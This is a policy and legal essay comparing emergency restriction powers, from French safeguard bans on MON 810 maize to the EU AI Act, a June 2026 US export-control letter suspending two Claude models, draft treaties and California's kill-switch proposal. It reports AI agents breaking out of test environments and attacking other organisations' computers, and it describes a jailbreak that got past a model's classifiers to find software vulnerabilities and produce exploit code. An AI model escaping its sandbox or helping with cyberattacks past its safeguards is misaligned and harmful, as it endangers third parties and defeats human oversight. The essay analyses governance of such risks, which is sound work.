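MON 810 is a maize that the American company Monsanto modified to produce a protein that kills certain insect pests. The Commission approved it in April 1998. France suspended its use in December 2007 and banned planting in February 2008. According to the trade publication eFeedLink (2011), the government argued that the maize would make pests resistant to insecticides and harm soil animals, monarch butterflies and honeybees.

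In October 2008 EFSA found no new scientific evidence in the French file that would change its view that MON 810 was safe. France kept the ban. In February 2009 the Commission asked the member states' committee to make France and Greece lift their bans, but the committee did not reach the required majority. The outcome then depended on the lawsuits that seed companies and maize growers had filed against the French ban in February 2008.

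The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the ban in 2011. The government then issued two more, and the court annulled both. Each time the court found that the government had not shown the serious risk that EU law requires for such a ban.

| French planting ban | EFSA finds no new evidence of risk | Annulment | Time between ban and annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2008 | October 2008, after about 9 months | 28 November 2011 | Almost 46 months |
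| 16 March 2012 | May 2012, after about 2 months | 1 August 2013 | More than 16 months |
| 14 March 2014 | August 2014, after about 5 months | 15 April 2016 | 25 months |

The annulments gave farmers little practical help. The first two came after the spring sowing season, and each time the government had a new ban in place by mid-March of the following year, before most farmers sow maize. A company could therefore win every case and still sell almost no seed. In June 2014, the French parliament also passed a law banning the cultivation of genetically modified maize.

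The EU resolved the conflict with a directive of March 2015, which lets states ban the growing of an approved genetically modified crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. They do not have to show an emergency or evidence that EFSA is wrong. France and most other member states asked to be excluded from the MON 810 authorisation, and the Commission confirmed these exclusions in March 2016. The Conseil d'État annulled the third French ban a month later, but French farmers still could not plant the maize because of the exclusion.

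An emergency clause suited this dispute poorly because France had a lasting objection to growing the crop, not an urgent risk that further study could confirm or dismiss. Three EFSA opinions could not settle that objection, whereas the 2015 directive let states act on such objections openly. The directive covers only cultivation, so it does not let a state ban imports of the maize.

### How much evidence a state needs

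The first French case led to the main judgment on safeguard clauses. The Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance, and the Court ruled in *Monsanto and Others* (C-58/10 and joined cases) on 8 September 2011.

France had relied partly on a 2001 directive, which required a state to have "detailed grounds" for considering a modified crop a risk. The Court held that the stricter Article 34 of the 2003 regulation on genetically modified food and feed applied to products in MON 810's position. Under Article 34, it must be evident that a product is likely to pose a serious risk, and states must follow the procedure in the General Food Law.

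The Court read this as a significant risk that "clearly jeopardises" health or the environment. A state must establish the risk with new evidence based on reliable scientific data, and a "purely hypothetical" risk is not enough. Even though the measure is temporary, the state's risk assessment must be as complete as possible in the circumstances. The evidence can be somewhat incomplete, but the state must have it before imposing the restriction.

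The state must also inform the Commission by the time it adopts the measure. France published its first order on 6 December 2007 and, by its own account, notified the Commission on 9 February 2008. National courts can review a measure until the EU decides. After that, the factual and legal findings in the EU decision bind those courts.

The French Ministry of Ecology's *Arrêt de la Cour de Justice de l’Union Européenne* (2011) responded to the judgment by saying that the minister's environmental concerns had not changed and that France would use a new safeguard clause if necessary.

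In *Fidenato* (C-111/16), decided on 13 September 2017, the Court considered whether precaution alone could justify an emergency ban. Italy had asked the Commission in 2013 to prohibit the cultivation of MON 810 maize, and the Commission had replied that it saw no urgency. Italy banned planting anyway that July. In September 2013, EFSA found no new evidence of risk in the Italian file. Italian prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato and two other farmers with planting the maize in breach of the ban.

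The precautionary principle in the General Food Law allows provisional measures where scientists have identified a possible harm but remain uncertain about it. The Court held that this principle cannot replace the test in Article 34. The principle can influence how a court reads the evidence, but the state must still show that the product is evidently likely to pose a serious risk.

The judgment also lets a government that meets the conditions keep or renew its ban until the EU decides to extend, amend or end it. The Commission does not have to adopt emergency measures when no serious risk is evident. If it does nothing, a national ban can last for years.

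Both judgments concerned genetically modified crops, but French courts now apply *Monsanto* to other food. France's reasoning for banning E171 therefore looks vulnerable, because the government had stressed precaution and inconclusive evidence. A court might have accepted the ban if it gave enough weight to the possible cancer risk, but EFSA's 2019 opinion would have been strong evidence against the ban.

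### Disguised protection and early warning

A government can also describe a trade barrier as a health measure and use a safeguard clause to protect its own farmers or manufacturers from competition while the review goes on. The treaty limits safeguard measures to non-economic reasons, and Article 114(9) lets the Commission or another state go directly to the Court of Justice if a government misuses its powers. But a motive is hard to prove, and a measure that helps local producers may also protect health.

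The charge is weak in the two older French cases. The E171 order applied to all food sold in France, wherever it was made. French producers may have had a small advantage, because the government had been urging them for months to find substitutes. The MON 810 ban hurt French businesses as well as Monsanto. The French maize growers' association and French seed companies such as Limagrain were among those that sued.

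France's order of January 2026 is a harder case because it targets only food from outside the EU. It suspends imports of certain fruits, vegetables and cereals with measurable residues of mancozeb, glufosinate, carbendazim, benomyl or thiophanate-methyl. European farmers may not use these pesticides, but EU law still allows residues in imported food up to set limits. The order therefore removes a competitive advantage for foreign growers as well as a possible health risk.

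The French government (2026) based the order on its 23 December 2025 request to the Commission and on the Commission's failure to act by 5 January. Fruit and vegetable importers complained that the Commission had only two weeks to act, over the Christmas holidays. They also argued that the ban was disproportionate and that the government had misused its power.

In *Chambre syndicale des importateurs français de fruits et légumes* (2026), the Conseil d'État rejected all the importers' claims on 13 May, four months after they sued. It held that Article 54 sets no minimum waiting time and that a state may inform the Commission as late as the day it adopts the measure. The importers had suggested labels advising people to wash the food, but the court thought these would not protect health well enough. It dismissed the claim of misuse in one sentence, as not established.

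The scientific evidence was stronger than in the MON 810 cases and included EFSA work from 2023 and 2024 that proposed lower residue limits for several of the pesticides. The Commission had drafted lower limits for three of them in July 2024, but the European Parliament objected that September because it wanted to stop allowing such residues altogether. The EU institutions agreed there was a problem but had not fixed it, the situation in which a safeguard clause is most useful.

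None of this rules out an economic motive. A court can check the evidence for a restriction more easily than a minister's reasons for wanting it, and under the *Monsanto* test it checks the evidence. The French order also ends after a year, or earlier if the Commission adopts suitable measures, which limits the benefit to local producers if the health case proves weak.

The usual defence of safeguard clauses is that one state may notice a risk before others do, because its people are more exposed or its scientists have looked harder. The Conseil d'État accepted part of this argument when it held that a lack of similar bans elsewhere does not prove there is no risk. Requiring several states to agree before any could act would prevent some protectionist bans, but it would also delay justified ones until the harm had appeared in several countries.

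Yet a state that is first to notice a risk usually has little evidence, so the *Monsanto* test is hardest to meet at that stage. A purely scientific court review in 2019 might well have ended France's E171 ban, which the whole EU adopted less than three years later. A lower standard of proof would have helped France, but it would also have made the MON 810 bans easier to defend.

### The same design in the AI Act

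The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a similar procedure in Articles 79 to 82. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products follow the rules, can restrict an AI system in their own country before the EU has reached a common view. The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose AI models, which these articles do not cover.

| Article | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
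| 79 | A system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and breaches the Act | The operator must correct the problem within 15 working days at most; if it does not, the authority restricts or withdraws the system provisionally |
| 80 | A provider has classified a system as not high-risk, but the authority thinks it is | The authority checks the classification and can order the provider to comply, with the restrictions in Article 79 available if it refuses |
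| 81 | Another state objects to a national restriction, or the Commission considers it contrary to EU law | The Commission consults the state and the operator, then decides whether the restriction is justified |
| 82 | A high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | The authority orders the operator to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews the order |

A national authority that provisionally restricts a system under Article 79 must notify the Commission and the other states, which have three months to object. If none of them does, the restriction counts as justified, and the other states must also take appropriate measures against the system. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months from the original notice to decide whether the restriction is justified. Where the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring, the periods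 are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

These deadlines correct the main weakness of the food procedure. Under Article 54, a national ban stays in force in one country if the EU does not act, whereas under the AI Act the restriction extends across the Union if no one objects, so states that disagree have a reason to object quickly. A six-month limit would have required a decision on E171 by October 2019, before the reproductive study was ready, and the Commission would probably have had to reject the French ban. Article 81 of the AI Act also does not require an opinion from an independent scientific body like EFSA, so the Commission may have to judge a technical dispute quickly and with less outside advice.

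The grounds for action are also narrow. A provisional restriction under Article 79 requires a breach of the Act as well as a risk. Article 82 covers only high-risk systems that comply with the Act, and it sets no deadline for the Commission's review. An authority that discovered a dangerous new capability in a system outside the high-risk categories might have no ground to act under either article.

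Articles 79 to 82 have applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not postpone the safeguard procedure. So for now, authorities can use the procedure mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules, such as a chatbot that does not disclose that it is an AI. Articles 80 and 82 will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

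No national authority appears to have announced a restriction under these articles by early October 2026. Even if one had notified a measure in August, the Commission would have until February 2027 to rule on an objection, unless the case involved a prohibited practice.

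## The June 2026 United States order on two Claude models

On 12 June 2026 the United States Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that no foreign national could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without an export licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models).

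The order came three days after the models' release, whereas Britain's methoxetamine order and the DEA's fentanyl class order each took a month or more. The Commerce Department could act so quickly because it used a private letter to one company, which requires no notice, public finding or vote.

### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. It released Fable 5 to the public with additional safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help a cyberattack. Both are hosted, so users send requests to a server and never hold a copy of the model. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

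| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The letter arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
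| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The partial easing on 26 June covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, Fortune reported (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The letter applied to foreign nationals abroad and inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. American citizens and lawful permanent residents were still allowed to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them in real time. Checking users at login would not have been enough, because many reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for internal tools and automated systems that might pass a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without anyone noticing.

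During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. If the company can now sort its users by nationality, a future order could cut off only foreign nationals. That would do less damage in the United States, but it might also make the government more willing to issue such an order.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

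Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Officials considered the jailbreak serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis by University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026), quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also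 reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The person said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic objected publicly on the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Anthropic later found in tests that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, at least eight, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an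 exploit.

If those results are right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, especially since it did not restrict Chinese models. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the outcome, and it tested only the examples in Amazon's report. Officials were worried about what else the technique might have unlocked, which those tests don't establish. The government does not appear to have published an assessment that would settle the matter.

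Some reports gave another motive, a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

Hoefer, a government relations strategist, identified the main policy question behind the factual dispute as whether a government should restrict a model only when it gives an adversary something not available elsewhere, or whenever it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic was arguing for the narrower test. A serious argument for the broader one is that nobody can take back a capability after it has spread, and proof that a model offers something new may arrive too late. The broader test is also easier to apply, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do.

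But nearly every frontier model has some capability that could count as sensitive. Anthropic warned that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. That is hard to reconcile with the broader test, so officials needed evidence that Fable 5 was different.

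The selective treatment also led critics to suspect retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. This does not prove that the Commerce Department acted in bad faith, but a public finding with reasons would have made the suspicion easier to test.

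### How an is-informed letter works

American export controls normally work through a public list, the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes. Anyone exporting an item on the list may need a licence, depending on the destination. The bureau can instead send one company an is-informed letter to notify it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately. Competitors with a similar product have no new duties and may never learn that the letter exists.

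Before June 2026 the bureau had used these letters against hardware exports, such as Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

One legal basis for the order was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order covered foreigners of every nationality, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

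The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. Under section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, control should proceed as follows:

1. An interagency process led by the President identifies emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It must consider how far other countries have developed them and whether controls would work, and it must include a period for public comment.
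2. The Commerce Department sets controls on the technologies identified in this way. It can use "interim controls", and the Act gives the example of informing a person that an export needs a licence.
3. The State Department proposes that international export control groups adopt the same controls. If they have not done so after three years, the responsible American agency may decide whether to continue alone.
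4. The Commerce Department reports to Congress on its actions at least every 180 days.

The Act therefore allows an emergency letter, but apparently only for a technology that the interagency process has already identified. Nothing in the public accounts of the order indicates that the process had identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The department could argue that it had identified advanced AI more generally, or that section 744.22 alone was sufficient, though that section is poorly suited to a worldwide restriction.

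The Act also forbids the department to use this provision against anything protected by section 1702(b) of the same title, which shields "informational materials" such as publications from certain sanctions. The Harvard Law Review essay treats that protection as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack, but section 4817, which the letter cited, incorporates it. Legion argues in its lawsuit that the protection applies here. It is unsettled whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials, but Legion's argument fits the statute better than the essay suggests.

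### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if the department has the authority to control the models, it must still identify an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A typical case would be giving a Chinese engineer in California the design of a restricted chip.

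A user of Fable 5 receives nothing comparable, only answers to requests. The model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, stay on the server. In a 2016 rule cited in the Harvard Law Review, the bureau explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

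The department's best argument may be based on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough replies can reproduce part of a model's ability, access to the model starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The essay counters that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

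Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the answers themselves might be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include an answer that helped someone build a cyberattack tool. This avoids the problem of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. However, it would justify controls on particular answers more readily than a ban on all use, and the letter named the two models without listing any controlled items their answers might help produce.

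He considered the legal basis "plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public. The Harvard essay, written with access to the text, called that basis novel and uncertain. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners using controlled American technology remotely. This gives critics some support, because the House would have had less reason to pass the bill if existing law clearly covered such use.

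The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving them access probably is a release of technology. But a control limited to the weights would not have applied to ordinary users, and it could have excluded some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

### The 0Y521 category and satellite-imagery software

The bureau already had a procedure for temporarily listing new technologies, the 0Y521 series, which it created in 2012 for items that should be controlled but fit no existing entry on the Commerce Control List. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the Defense and State Departments must agree that the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control.

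An entry lasts one year. The bureau can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed international controls on the item. After three years, any further extension needs a formal decision by the head of the bureau. If nobody extends the entry or moves the item elsewhere on the list, the entry lapses and the item returns to the category for ordinary goods, which generally need no licence for most destinations.

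In January 2020 the bureau used the series for software that helps analyse satellite images. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for every destination except Canada. The rule covered only software that trains a type of neural network to recognise objects, such as vehicles or houses, and performs all four listed functions. One function was adjusting sample images for scale, colour and rotation, so the rule would not have covered a program that skipped this step.

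The restriction took effect on publication, and the public then had 60 days to comment. The government promptly proposed international controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Because of the pandemic, the group did not meet formally in 2020 and had too little time to deal with the proposal in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore used both available extensions. Its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the restriction to January 2023. The one-year restriction thus became a three-year one, though each extension required a public explanation.

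The table sets this listing beside the 2026 letter, using the same seven features as the 1985 fentanyl order.

| Feature | Letter to Anthropic, 2026 | Satellite-imagery software, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A technology essential to national security, or a military-intelligence use; the letter gave no specific finding on either | A significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy reasons |
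| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, with the agreement of Defense and State |
| Evidence | Amazon's report and an unpublished government assessment | The rule gave a conclusion but no supporting evidence |
| Scope | Two named models and all foreign nationals | Any software with four listed functions, from any company |
| Duration | No reported expiry date, and the Act sets none for interim controls | One year, extended to three |
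| Review | Talks between the government and the company, with tests of new safeguards | Public comments and a proposal to an international group |
| Way out | The department lifted the controls after 18 days | Transfer to a permanent entry, extension or lapse |

The older procedure's main advantages were an expiry date, agreement from other departments and a rule that applied equally to competing products. It did not require better evidence. A 0Y521 entry for AI models could have described a level of cyber capability, which would have required officials to specify the threshold.

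A 0Y521 listing would have been slower than a letter, though perhaps not by much. An official signed the 2020 rule on 17 December 2019, and it took effect 20 days later, after the holidays. The June restriction began and ended within 18 days. A faster procedure could combine the two, with an immediate letter that expires after a few weeks unless the bureau publishes a 0Y521 entry. But listing a model as software would not have settled whether using it remotely is an export.

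The bureau also could not rely on its earlier listing of model weights. The Biden administration had created an entry for the weights of certain advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The online regulations still included the licence requirement on 8 June 2026, four days before the letter, which probably made it harder for companies to work out what the law required.

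### What Anthropic accepted

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

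- Government evaluators get earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards before a broad release.
- The company notifies officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and shares its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

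Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic was already doing. Its announcement set no penalties for breaking them, but the government had just shown that it could shut the models down again.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, considered both the new safeguards and those in place when the order arrived extraordinarily strong. Even if that assessment was right, the earlier safeguards could still have had a dangerous gap.

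The order had no known end date, so the company could not just wait for it to expire. It was losing business every day and preparing to sell shares to the public. Its decision to negotiate is therefore weak evidence that the conditions were necessary or that the order was lawful.

Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. This could give governments a clearer threshold for acting. But the first criterion incorporates the narrower test that Anthropic argued for in June, and some of the companies drafting the scale make products that it would be used to judge.

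### Congress, the courts and later orders

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. He testified that it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments help review export licence applications, but they need not approve an is-informed letter. Kessler was describing the bureau's general practice, and his answer does not cover the interagency step that section 4817 requires before interim controls.

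Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm the report but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". When she asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Jayapal criticised the enforcement as ad hoc. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, questioned whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily bring more national security. The President had set up a voluntary pre-release review on 2 June. Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had tools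 to limit a model's spread if they did not follow it, which makes the review look less voluntary.

Outside Congress, many commentators accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release but objected to this method. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to create a licensing framework with standards and a defined process. Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies. Anthropic also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

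The order also did harm that continued after 30 June and extended beyond the United States. An article in Lawfare argued that it had damaged foreign users' trust in American AI, and noted that a Japanese laboratory was advertising its own model as free from the risk of export controls. That advertising is little evidence of how many customers left, but a business that has lost an essential tool overnight has good reason to arrange a substitute.

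Legion's lawsuit could have produced the first ruling on these questions. The company makes litigation software and has employees in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. It asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Challengers have to make broad claims like this because the Act exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public and from the general statute on court review of agency decisions. A defendant prosecuted under a drug order can contest the order at trial, as the Supreme Court assumed in *Touby*, but neither Anthropic, which obeyed the letter, nor Legion, which was only a customer, had that opportunity.

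The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. American courts normally dismiss a case when the dispute has ended, with a narrow exception for short-lived government actions likely to affect the same party again. No court appears to have ruled on the order by December 2026.

The bureau also does not appear to have published a rule on hosted models or sent another company a similar letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI in June to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but that was a request, not an order. The lack of other known letters is weak evidence that none exist, because the public learned of this one only when Anthropic announced it.

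## Who should be able to trigger a provisional restriction on AI

The Commerce Department issued the June 2026 order alone, and the order cut off users around the world who had no say in American policy. Some proposals would give a comparable power to an international official, a group of national institutes or the state of California, and EU law already gives the European Commission one. Nobody appears to have used any of these powers in an emergency, so the main evidence of how they would work is the wording of the proposals and the law.

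### Thirty days under two draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction, and has drafted two treaties to stop anyone from building it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, proposes an agency with a council of fifteen states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council that begins with only the United States and China.

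Both drafts ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. They require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. By 2025 about 30 models had used more than ten times the proposed maximum, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the US–China draft. The drafters call their numbers best guesses and expect governments to revise them.

Each draft puts a director-general in charge of a technical body and lets that person immediately change the training limits, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

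| | Fifteen-state draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others later |
| Vote to keep a change after thirty days | Consensus if members reach it within 24 hours, otherwise a majority of those voting | Consensus |
| Can one government block approval? | No | Yes, if it is on the council |
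| Vote to appoint or recall the director-general | Two-thirds | Consensus |

The fifteen-state council needs ten members present to make decisions. Keeping a restriction would therefore take eight votes if all fifteen members voted and six if only ten did, so it could remain even if the United States and China both voted against it.

Suppose that on 1 March a laboratory publishes a method that makes training ten times more efficient. The director-general responds by lowering the maximum from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A company that was about to start a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP must cancel it.

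| Date | Fifteen-state draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 1 March | The lower limit applies at once. The director-general could presumably withdraw it, but the clause gives the council no express power to end it early | The lower limit applies at once. The director-general could presumably withdraw it, and the United States or China might be able to veto it |
| Day 30, 30 March | Last day without council approval | Last day without council approval |
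| Day 31, 31 March | The limit stays if a majority has approved it; otherwise the old one returns | The limit stays only if both governments have approved it; either can bring back the old one by refusing |

The US–China draft is ambiguous about whether a council member can veto an emergency change before its thirty days are up. Under the draft, emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", but each member also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues comment that those decisions stand only if no member vetoes them, and MIRI describes emergency changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which is consistent with an early end. If the veto applies from the start, either government could cancel the lower limit on the afternoon of 1 March.

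Both drafts let the director-general act when "inaction poses a security risk". Neither defines whose security counts, how likely or serious the risk must be, or what evidence the director-general needs. Neither requires the risk to be imminent, although an American temporary drug order does. Almost any advance in AI creates some security risk, so this condition would rarely prevent the director-general from acting. The main safeguard is the thirty-day limit, but neither draft forbids the director-general to make the same change again on day 31.

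The drafts also let the technical body halt a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This pause has no time limit and lasts until the body considers the runs safe to continue. A director-general who expected to lose the council vote could use this power to keep some of the same runs paused.

The US–China draft also requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Either side can refuse, so one government could block a single run indefinitely without showing an emergency, although it could not keep a general restriction in force by itself after day 30.

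### National safety institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let these institutes trigger a pause. The institutes would set a computing threshold and evaluate every model above it at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that work on the model stopped.

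The main advantage is that the people making the finding would have seen the model before release and tested it themselves, with access to its internal workings. An ordinary regulator usually has to ask the company for this information after something has gone wrong.

But security rules may limit an institute's most sensitive tests to models developed in its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. The American institute would then have the best evidence about American models while working for a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. The proposal also sets no expiry date for a pause and no rule for what happens when institutes disagree.

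The tests are still unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and the British institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Righetti's point that a model able to do a dangerous task in a test is not necessarily dangerous, although one that cannot do it is probably safe in that respect. A model may answer biology questions well, for example, without being able to help a novice make a weapon.

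Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would provide much better evidence but would probably take too long for an emergency decision. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe. An institute could then act on doubt alone, as the EU did with the food colouring E171. This would speed up restrictions but make mistaken ones more common.

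### The European Commission and its scientific panel

The EU already has a power that could serve in an emergency. Its AI Act makes the Commission responsible for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into other products. The procedure for these models is separate from the national one in Articles 79 to 82:

1. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert". It needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the Act's stricter category for systemic risk.
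2. The Commission can then demand information from the company and evaluate the model.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first negotiate with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises binding.

Article 93 calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

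The Act thus has a panel of scientists issue alerts but leaves the decision to restrict a model to the Commission, which can also act without an alert. This separation protects companies from a panel that is too easily alarmed. However, the Commission can leave an alert unanswered, because the Act sets no deadline for acting on one.

Unlike an emergency listing, Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction and requires no full review afterwards, so a measure adopted on early evidence could stay in force indefinitely. The company's main protection would be to challenge it in the EU courts.

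The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have announced a restriction under Article 93 in the first four months. No scientific panel alert appears to have become public either, though the panel could have sent a confidential one.

### California's shutdown proposal

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies to recommend ways to require a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. He had vetoed a bill that would have required one two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He changed his position after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.

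The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal to let the state halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

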